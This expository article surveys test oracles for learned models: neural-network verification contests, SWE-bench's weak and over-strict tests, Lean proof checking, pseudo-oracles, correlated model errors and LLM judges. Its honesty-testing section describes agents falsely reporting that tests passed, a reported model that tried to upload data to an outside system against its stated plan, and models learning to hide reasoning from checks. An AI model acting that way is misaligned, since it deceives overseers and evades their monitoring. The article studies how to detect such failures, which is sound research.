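A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allowed changes to only one pixel, which makes the region of inputs to check much smaller. The transformers are tiny, but their calculations are harder to bound, and the people who proposed those problems had removed the easy ones. VGG-16 was also the largest network the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model is about 500 times larger than VGG-16.

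Some problems involve a relation between two outputs. One set includes networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, and some of its properties require a larger input to give a larger estimate. This is a metamorphic relation, but the verifier proves it for all pairs of inputs in a region instead of testing a sample. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in that set. A file format the organisers introduced in 2026 makes it easier to write properties about several networks or several runs of one network.

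### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is also software and can contain bugs. Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample. There is no similarly quick check for a "holds" verdict, so the organisers accept it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT received full points because no tool found a counterexample. Its verdicts may all have been correct, but a mistake would probably have gone unnoticed because most images with known counterexamples had been left out of this set in advance. ACT also gave ten wrong verdicts on other problems.

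To catch such mistakes, the competition includes problems with known answers. One set consists of 100 logic puzzles converted into neural networks, and half of the puzzles have a solution. A deliberately simple tool gave 14 wrong verdicts on this set. Over the whole main track, α,β-CROWN had one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to supply a proof with each "holds" verdict.

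Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, so an input very close to the boundary may break the property on one machine and meet it on another. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite verdicts and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the region. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't prove another tool wrong.

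### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

The main objection to written specifications is that they don't exist for the tasks where people most want learned models. Seca notes that many desired properties are hard to state formally and often require specialist knowledge (*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, 2021). Nobody can write down, for example, which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Kang and colleagues add that people may disagree about the right answer even for a single image.

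This is a good argument against expecting a complete specification, but a partial one can still expose faults. The rule that a car shouldn't flicker doesn't require a definition of a car, and the collision rule catches a dangerous instruction without determining the best turn. For predictions about the physical world, the laws of physics supply further conditions. One set of competition problems uses networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The power flowing into and out of each point must balance, to within a set tolerance, whatever the best plan is. α,β-CROWN found violations of this and similar limits in 6 of the 69 problems and proved that the limits held in 62.

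Language is harder because a verifier works with numbers, and the meaning of a sentence has no exact boundary. The safeNLP problems cover small text classifiers, such as one that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers took a sentence, generated rewordings, and used another model to convert each version into 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around these points and required the classifier to give the correct answer everywhere in it. This held for 418 boxes and failed for 662.

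The proof is exact for the box, but the box only approximates the set of sentences that mean the same thing. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so verification can fail even when no real sentence would fool the classifier. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

For open-ended text, testers can specify the length, the format or a required fact, but they would struggle to specify what makes an explanation helpful. Partial specifications are therefore most useful when the important faults break rules that someone can state.

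### Reports that may not match the system's judgement

Sometimes a tester can state the rule exactly and still be unable to check it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose testing whether a system's claims match its own judgement. For a statement p, such as "all tests passed", let J(p) be 1 if the model judges p to be true when it makes its report and 0 if it judges p to be false. Let R(p) be 1 if the report affirms p and 0 if it denies p. The system has an honesty bug if it was required to report faithfully and

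J(p) ≠ R(p) for at least one p.

Suppose that an agent runs a set of software tests and reports that all of them passed. Whether the report is accurate and whether it is honest are separate questions:

| What the log shows | Agent's judgement | Report accurate? | Report honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test failed | One test failed | no | no |
| One test failed | All passed | no | yes |
| All passed | One test failed | yes | no |
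| One test failed | Unknown | no | inconclusive |

The output is the same in all four rows. A tester who also has the log can check whether the report is accurate, but still can't determine J(p). Even a perfect oracle for factual correctness would therefore not be an oracle for honesty. The definition also excludes deception that the task permits, as when a model playing a werewolf in the party game claims to be a villager. It covers only explicit claims, so a report that omits the failed test but doesn't say that everything passed has no honesty bug.

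Xiao and colleagues suggest two sources of evidence about J(p). The more direct one is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. If a model writes in its reasoning that one test failed and then reports that all passed, this supports a fail verdict. This inference assumes that the reasoning text reflects the model's actual judgement, which may be false or only partly true. The AI company Cohere reported a case in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next described in its reasoning replying without using any tools, but then tried to upload data to an outside system. Some providers also show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

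The other source is the model's answers to questions asked afterwards, which do not require access to its reasoning. But the model's judgement may have changed in the meantime, or the question itself may change it. If neither source is adequate, Xiao and colleagues want the verdict to remain "inconclusive" rather than count as a pass. They propose a research programme and give no error rates for either method. They also warn developers against training a model directly to pass a check on its reasoning text, because the model may learn to hide its reasoning.

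## Running the output: unit tests and proof checkers

A tester who doubts an agent's report that all tests passed can run the tests again. A computer can execute a program, and it can check a formal proof step by step. The verdict then depends on the program or proof itself, not on how often the model has been right before. But someone has to choose the tests or write the statement to be proved, and a mistake there can make the verdict wrong even when the computer runs the tests or checks the proof correctly.

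### From a bug report to a verdict

SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI coding agents from 2023, uses unit tests to judge repairs to real software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request about one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers have since resolved it.
2. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests.
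3. The agent edits the code. Programmers call such a set of edits a patch.
4. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the developers' own fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after that fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else.
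5. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

In one simple task, a function in the algebra program SymPy crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test runs the function on that text and checks the result.

A patch can pass unit tests without resembling the developers' code, so tests can accept correct patches that a text comparison might reject. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' version.

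However, the developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix, not to judge every possible one. In another task, a user reported that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored its "copy" setting. The test requires a warning whose exact wording the developers had settled in a discussion that the agent can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer thought the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for this or other reasons, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

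### Wrong patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches by three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

They also compared each patch with the developers' own fix (the reference patch). A language model wrote tests that should pass with one of the two patches and fail with the other. It succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). One of these patches addressed a bug in SymPy, which rejected ordinary points with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when automatic evaluation was off. The reference patch corrected the faulty check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This stopped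 the error but also let through points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

A patch can differ from the reference patch without being wrong, because the issue may not specify the behaviour. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't tell whether the other 51 were right. If the sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, or as many as 31% if every undecided patch was wrong too.

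In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests. They first used GPT-5 to add tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. They then had the model write wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, which came from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

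One task was to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches do not. Those patches passed the original test, which tried only a text password, but failed a new test that used a number. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. A reader could therefore argue that the 25 patches aren't wrong and that the new test enforces a detail of the reference patch.

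Passing is even weaker evidence if the agent used the same tests to write the patch. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that ran generated tests on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 229 first attempts that passed the generated tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the system used the generated tests to revise its patches, 251 passed them, but 64 of those (25.5%) failed the hidden tests.

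### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flaws, mostly in the tests, that could make a correct patch fail.

This rate applies only to the audited tasks, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI picked them because a model often failed them, and unfair tests are one reason a model fails. About 82 of them are flawed, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Nobody reviewed the remaining 362 tasks, so the audit has no figure for them.

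In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the developers' code. In one task, a tool that draws diagrams of programs had to be changed to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that works but names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. For example, the tests for one SymPy task cover three bugs in the same function, because the developers had fixed them together, but the task describes only one of them.

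Over-strict tests also make some passes suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter named edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly call for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that it drew on release notes from its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

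*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates how many of the full 500 tasks have over-strict tests. The study ran two language models on each issue and its tests, and flagged the 117 tasks (23%) for which both models predicted that some reasonable, correct patch would fail. This method flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier reviews and results had shown to have over-strict tests, and 4% of those shown to be fair. Those were clear cases, so the method may make more mistakes on borderline tasks. The 30 leading agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

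### The successor has both faults

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) introduced 1,865 harder tasks from 41 software projects. People checked every task and added context to ensure it was solvable. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* nevertheless estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the February recommendation.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

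Some faults cause false alarms, such as over-strict tests or a description that omits or contradicts what the tests require. Tests that barely check the requested feature cause misses. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. OpenAI's filter turned up more over-strict tests, possibly because it used records of failed attempts.

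Broken tasks don't always lower scores. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks fails only 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that are broken by the smaller count, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorization.

Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with a drop of 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so even a benchmark that is hard for models can evidently have weak tests.

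### Trading misses for false alarms

Let A(T) be the set of patches that pass every test in T. If a tester adds further tests T′, the patches that still pass are

A(T ∪ T′) = A(T) ∩ A(T′).

This set can't be larger than A(T). As Wu and colleagues point out, running more tests on a fixed collection of patches can only shrink the accepted set or leave it unchanged. The added tests therefore can't increase the number of misses or reduce the number of false alarms.

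Suppose 100 patches pass, 80 of them correct and 20 wrong. New tests reject 15 of the wrong patches and 8 of the correct ones. The share of passing patches that are correct rises from 80% to 94% (72 out of 77), but a tenth of the correct patches now fail.

Yu and colleagues checked for this problem by inspecting their added tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, the tests enforced behaviour particular to the reference patch. The team revised or removed those tests before the final count of 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the count to 1,683. Nearly a quarter of the rejections therefore come from tasks whose added tests were initially unfair, and those rejections are valid only if the changes made the tests fair.

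Yu and colleagues treat 10.6% (53 of 500) as the rate at which their method rejects valid patches. Wu and colleagues object that this figure is actually the share of tasks with problematic tests. Such a test might reject dozens of correct patches in practice, or none. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches, but they sorted them by type of error, which doesn't show how many were correct.

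An older experiment that Wu and colleagues cite did distinguish mistaken labels from false alarms. Generated tests flagged 16 of 257 Java patches that researchers had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of those labels were mistaken and the other six flags were false alarms.

Loosening the tests has the opposite effect. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 relax the over-strict requirements in the tasks they had flagged, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. To see how many patches would pass merely because the tests were weaker, they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks, and in four of these, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% may be wrong in the same way, so Aggarwal and Hu treat the resulting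 rise in scores as an upper limit.

To measure both kinds of error, a tester needs some patches known to be correct and others known to be wrong. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides such patches for evaluating tests that language models write. Wu and colleagues report that the best system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch in 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one in only 9% of tasks. The labels "correct" and "wrong" come from the benchmarks' official tests, so errors in those tests carry over to the labels.

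### What a proof checker settles

Unit tests try a limited number of inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lean turns a proof into a proof object, which contains the whole argument in a basic form, and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks it against fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on the much larger software that helped build the proof. Anyone can export the proof object and check it on another machine.

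When a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, even if the model that wrote the proof usually gets things wrong. A rejection shows only that this particular proof doesn't work; the statement may still be true. With a partial oracle, by contrast, only a fail is conclusive.

The kernel is software too, and it has had at least one bug that threatened its soundness (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Programmers have therefore written several kernels independently, in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would reveal, according to a presentation by Lean (2026).

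A proof could also assume its conclusion, deliberately or by mistake, by declaring it an axiom. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package index, guards against this. The tester writes the statement in one file, the prover supplies the proof in another, and a list specifies the axioms the proof may use. The tester then needs to read only the first file and the definitions it relies on.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

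Xena, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Someone would find the mistake only by reading the statement carefully or trying to prove it.

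Other mistakes survive a proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that every continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary points.) Three formal versions look plausible:

| Formal version | Is it true? | Can a proof pass? |
|---|---|---|
| If K is compact and not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | yes, and it is what was meant | yes |
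| The same, without "not empty" | no, because an empty set contains no x | no |
| If K is compact and not empty, then for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | yes, but trivially: choose x = y | yes, easily |

A translation that is stronger than the original statement is often false, and then no proof of it can pass. A weaker translation is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it that doesn't establish the original statement.

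A program that comes with a proof of correctness can still be wrong if its formal specification is wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists errors in such specifications. One comes from subtraction on Lean's natural numbers, which stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If a specification uses this subtraction for the change in a bank balance, a program can report every loss as zero and still meet the specification.

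Language models can learn from Lean's error messages how to make a statement compile even when its meaning is wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean. Access to Lean's feedback made many more of its translations compile, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed a check of their meaning.

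Sometimes the formal statement is of something other than the paper's main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

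### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof, checked in Lean, that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The underlying question is one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, lets a solver prove any one of four statements. Two are that smooth solutions always exist, and the other two are that they can break down. Translating even a careful description like this into Lean involves choices. For example, the equation must hold from time zero onwards, but an ordinary derivative at time zero would also depend on what happened before then. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a formal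 version of the four statements, therefore uses a derivative taken only forward in time.

Proving a breakdown means showing that no function meets all the conditions for a smooth solution. If the translation into Lean accidentally adds a condition, fewer functions qualify, and the breakdown becomes easier to prove. Lean can't detect this because the altered statement is also legitimate mathematics, so someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal conditions with the official ones.

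Even when the formal and informal statements match, the written proof may not be the one Lean checked. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in its paper. If the formal statement is faithful, the theorem is proved either way, since Lean checked a complete argument for it. But if Hansen is right, a mathematician who wants to understand or reuse the paper's argument can't rely on Lean's check, because it covered a different argument.

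Hansen also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but a mathematician can still check a particular statement, though this can take a great deal of work. For example, Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

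For that theorem, a proof is itself good evidence that the definitions are right. If one of them described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad could go unnoticed, because a list with extra groups still contains all the real ones.

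## Using another model as the oracle

Unit tests and proof checkers don't work on most outputs of learned models, because a computer can't execute or formally check them. A tester can instead compare the output with that of a second system built for the same task, or ask a language model whether the output is acceptable. The second system or language model also makes mistakes, so both methods work best when it fails on different inputs from the model being tested.

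### Two programs for one task

In 1981, Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle, a separately built program that does the same job as the program being tested. It misses a fault whenever both programs give the same wrong output, so its value depends on how often that happens.

If two programs fail independently on shares p₁ and p₂ of inputs, both fail on a share p₁ × p₂. If each fails on one input in a thousand, both fail on only one in a million. Engineers used the same reasoning for N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program in live use and follows the majority. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their results differed too much.

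In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

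Six of the versions never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. They failed together on 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed. One Irvine version failed on all 323 of the tests that one Virginia version failed, whereas the expected number of shared failures for that pair under independence was 0.3.

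Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry and arithmetic. Four versions compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

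The experiment covered one problem, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. The experiment refutes the multiplication p₁ × p₂, but it doesn't show that comparing programs is useless. In about 80% of the cases where a version failed, no other version failed on that test, so a comparison with any of them would have exposed the fault. This figure would be lower for a typical version, because one unreliable version accounts for half of all the failures. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers work would do little to reduce correlated failures.

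Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, and some testers now have a model write several and treat the majority's output as the expected one. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) rank this method below comparing existing programs, and both below using an independently developed reference program, because versions from one model are the least likely to be independent.

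### Comparing libraries and networks

Pseudo-oracles suit the software libraries that carry out a neural network's calculations. Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019) point out in *CRADLE* that a dataset's labels are no use for finding faults in a library, because networks themselves make mistakes. If a trained network mistakes a dog for a fox, a correct library should output "fox". Checking the output against the label "dog" would raise a false alarm, and would pass a faulty library that output "dog".

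CRADLE instead runs the same trained network on several libraries. The libraries should give the same output apart from small rounding differences, whatever the photo shows. Pham and colleagues ran 30 trained networks on TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano with 11 datasets. They report 12 bugs and 104 distinct inconsistencies between the libraries. For every inconsistency, the tool also traced how it spread through the network to identify the functions that might have caused it.

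DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues published in 2017, runs several trained networks built for the same task on the same input and looks for disagreements. It also measures neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. This is like measuring how many lines of an ordinary program the tests have run. Marijan and Gotlieb note that tests can activate every neuron and still miss an error that all the compared networks share. Full coverage is also easy to reach, and a network tested that fully can still fail on slightly altered inputs.

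Two libraries running the same network should produce matching outputs, so a large difference indicates a bug in one of them. Two networks trained separately will differ on some inputs even if all the code is correct, as the 50 medical-imaging networks did. Their disagreement shows that an output is wrong, but not that the code has a bug.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option:

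| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

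The random baseline is somewhat too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Wrong labels also inflate the agreement, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as making the same mistake. This matters most for accurate models, which make few real mistakes.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when their errors are correlated. Consider two models that are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and random, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time, so about 2% of agreed answers are wrong. If instead both are wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, about 9% of agreed answers are wrong. That is still less than half the error rate of either model alone, but more than four times the rate with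 independent errors.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when their answers vary between runs. Each model answers a question five times, which gives 25 pairings of one model's answer with the other's. Suppose the right answer is A, one model answers B, B, B, A, A, and the other answers B, B, C, A, A. At least one answer is wrong in 21 pairings. In six of those, or 29%, both models give the same wrong answer, so comparing the two answers would miss the error.

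Models' errors are correlated on other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of any such correlation comes from the events, since an unexpected outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between the answer patterns of five models on 500 everyday calculations.

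A model's confidence may not help separate shared errors from right answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. They also tended to repeat their shared wrong answers from run to run. The sample is too small to show that the models chose the same wrong option more often than chance, and flawed questions could explain some of the cases.

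### What a judge model does

A judge model is a language model that decides whether another model's output is acceptable. The tester writes a prompt that contains the original request, the output and instructions for judging it. The prompt may also include a rubric, which is a list of criteria, or a reference answer. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes this as

ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the output, C is everything else the judge receives, and ŷ is the verdict. For a customer-service reply, C might include the customer's question and the company's refund policy, and the rubric might fail any reply that promises a refund the policy doesn't allow.

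*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study, describes two basic formats. In one, the judge scores a single answer. In the other, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 models, but single scores are more likely to shift when the tester changes the judge. A comparison also doesn't show whether an answer is correct, because the better of two answers can still be wrong.

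A judge model can give a different verdict when the tester repeats the same comparison. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) repeated a judge's comparisons and found that for 43% of pairs, the judge's chance of preferring a given answer was between 20% and 80%. For any such pair, two runs of the same judge disagree at least 32% of the time.

### What the verdict rests on

If a developer disputes a fail verdict, the tester must be able to justify it. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for software, and asked where each verdict's authority comes from. They leave out studies that test language models themselves, but the question also applies to such tests. Their running example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. It should return "no" for 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible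 by 400.

A judge could reach that verdict by reading the rule in the function's documentation or by relying on what it learned in training. The verdict looks the same, but only in the first case can somebody else check its basis. The instruction "decide whether this output is correct" doesn't count as a specification, because it doesn't describe what the function should do. Of the 83 studies, 22 used a judge model:

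| Main basis for the verdict | Studies with a judge model |
|---|---|
| The judge's own knowledge | 9 |
| A specification, such as documentation | 8 |
| Criteria that a person supplied for the occasion | 3 |
| The existing code or its tests | 1 |
| An earlier version of the program | 1 |
| A separate reference program | 0 |

In 42 of the 83 studies, the methods reached their verdicts without a specification, so they can be used on the many programs that don't have one. But Mughal and Bilal observe that an oracle that relies only on the model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it.

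In 65 of the studies, the language model wrote a check, usually an assertion, and another mechanism applied it to reach the verdict. Running an assertion gives a repeatable result, but whether that result is correct depends on the assertion, which may be based on a guess. Mughal and Bilal rank the bases for a verdict by how well a tester can defend it, and don't claim to have measured error rates. A bad specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested reference program.

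### A judge's agreement rate is an overall score

Testers usually justify a judge by how often it agrees with people. For example, the GPT-4 judge in the 2023 study agreed with experts 85% of the time. Like a model's accuracy, an agreement rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether any particular verdict is right.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong outputs but also flags 10% of right ones. A model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 (5%) are wrong.

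| | Output wrong | Output right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Judge passes it | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |

The judge is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 outputs, an agreement rate of 90%. But only 450 of the 1,400 outputs it flags are wrong (32%), and the rest are false alarms. Of the 8,600 outputs it passes, 50 are wrong (about 0.6%). A judge that passed every output would have a higher agreement rate, 95%, but would miss all 500 wrong outputs.

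In general, if a share e of outputs are wrong, and the judge flags a share t of the wrong outputs and f of the right ones, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong is

te / [te + f(1 − e)].

With t = 90% and f = 10%, the results depend heavily on how good the judged model is:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Agreement rate | Wrong among flagged outputs | Wrong among passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
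| 50% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.1% |

The agreement rate is the same in every row. A tester may find that nine in ten of a judge's flags are right on a set where half the outputs are wrong, then get mostly false alarms when using the same judge on a model that makes far fewer errors.

Even the 32% and the 0.6% are averages, so the 50 misses could all be in one language, or could all contain a mistake the judge would have made too.

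A tester who knows t and f can correct the overall score. The judge in the example flags 14% of outputs, and (14% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) gives the true error rate of 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into its estimate of a model's quality, and notes that most testers instead treat the judge's outputs as the truth or apply rough corrections. The correction fixes the overall score but doesn't change any individual verdict, so the 950 false alarms and 50 misses remain.

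### Judging a stronger model

The rates t and f also depend on which model the judge is checking. Kim and colleagues used each model's answers to mark the others. Each judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

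A judge model that shares errors with the models it scores can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and five more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. The judge accepts A's answers to the 80 questions and the 15 wrong answers it shares with A, for a score of 95. It accepts B's answers to the 80 but only five shared wrong answers, for a score of 85. The true scores are 85 for A and 95 for B.

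*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always occurs on two-option questions if every model is right wherever the judge is. It also shows that if the judge agrees with the truth at rate r, its score for a model can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. Without further information, a 90% agreement rate guarantees the right order only for two models more than 20 percentage points apart. To guarantee the order of models two points apart, the judge would have to agree with the truth on more than 99% of each model's answers.

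### How many labels a judge can save

A tester can remove this bias with human labels. In the example, the judge passes 86% of the 10,000 outputs. Suppose people label a random 400 of them and accept 380, while the judge passes 344 of the same 400. The judge's pass rate on this sample is nine percentage points too low, so the tester adds nine points to 86% and gets 95%.

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels the judge's verdicts can replace. Let ρ be the correlation between the true verdicts and the judge's verdicts. With the best weighting of the two, and an unlimited supply of free judge verdicts, n human labels are worth at most

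n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels without a judge. In the example, ρ² is about 0.25, so 400 labels and the judge together are as precise as about 535 labels alone.

Their main theorem limits ρ². Let b be the share of the evaluated model's outputs that are right, and let r again be the judge's agreement with the truth on those outputs. Then

if 0.5 ≤ r ≤ b, ρ² ≤ 0.5,

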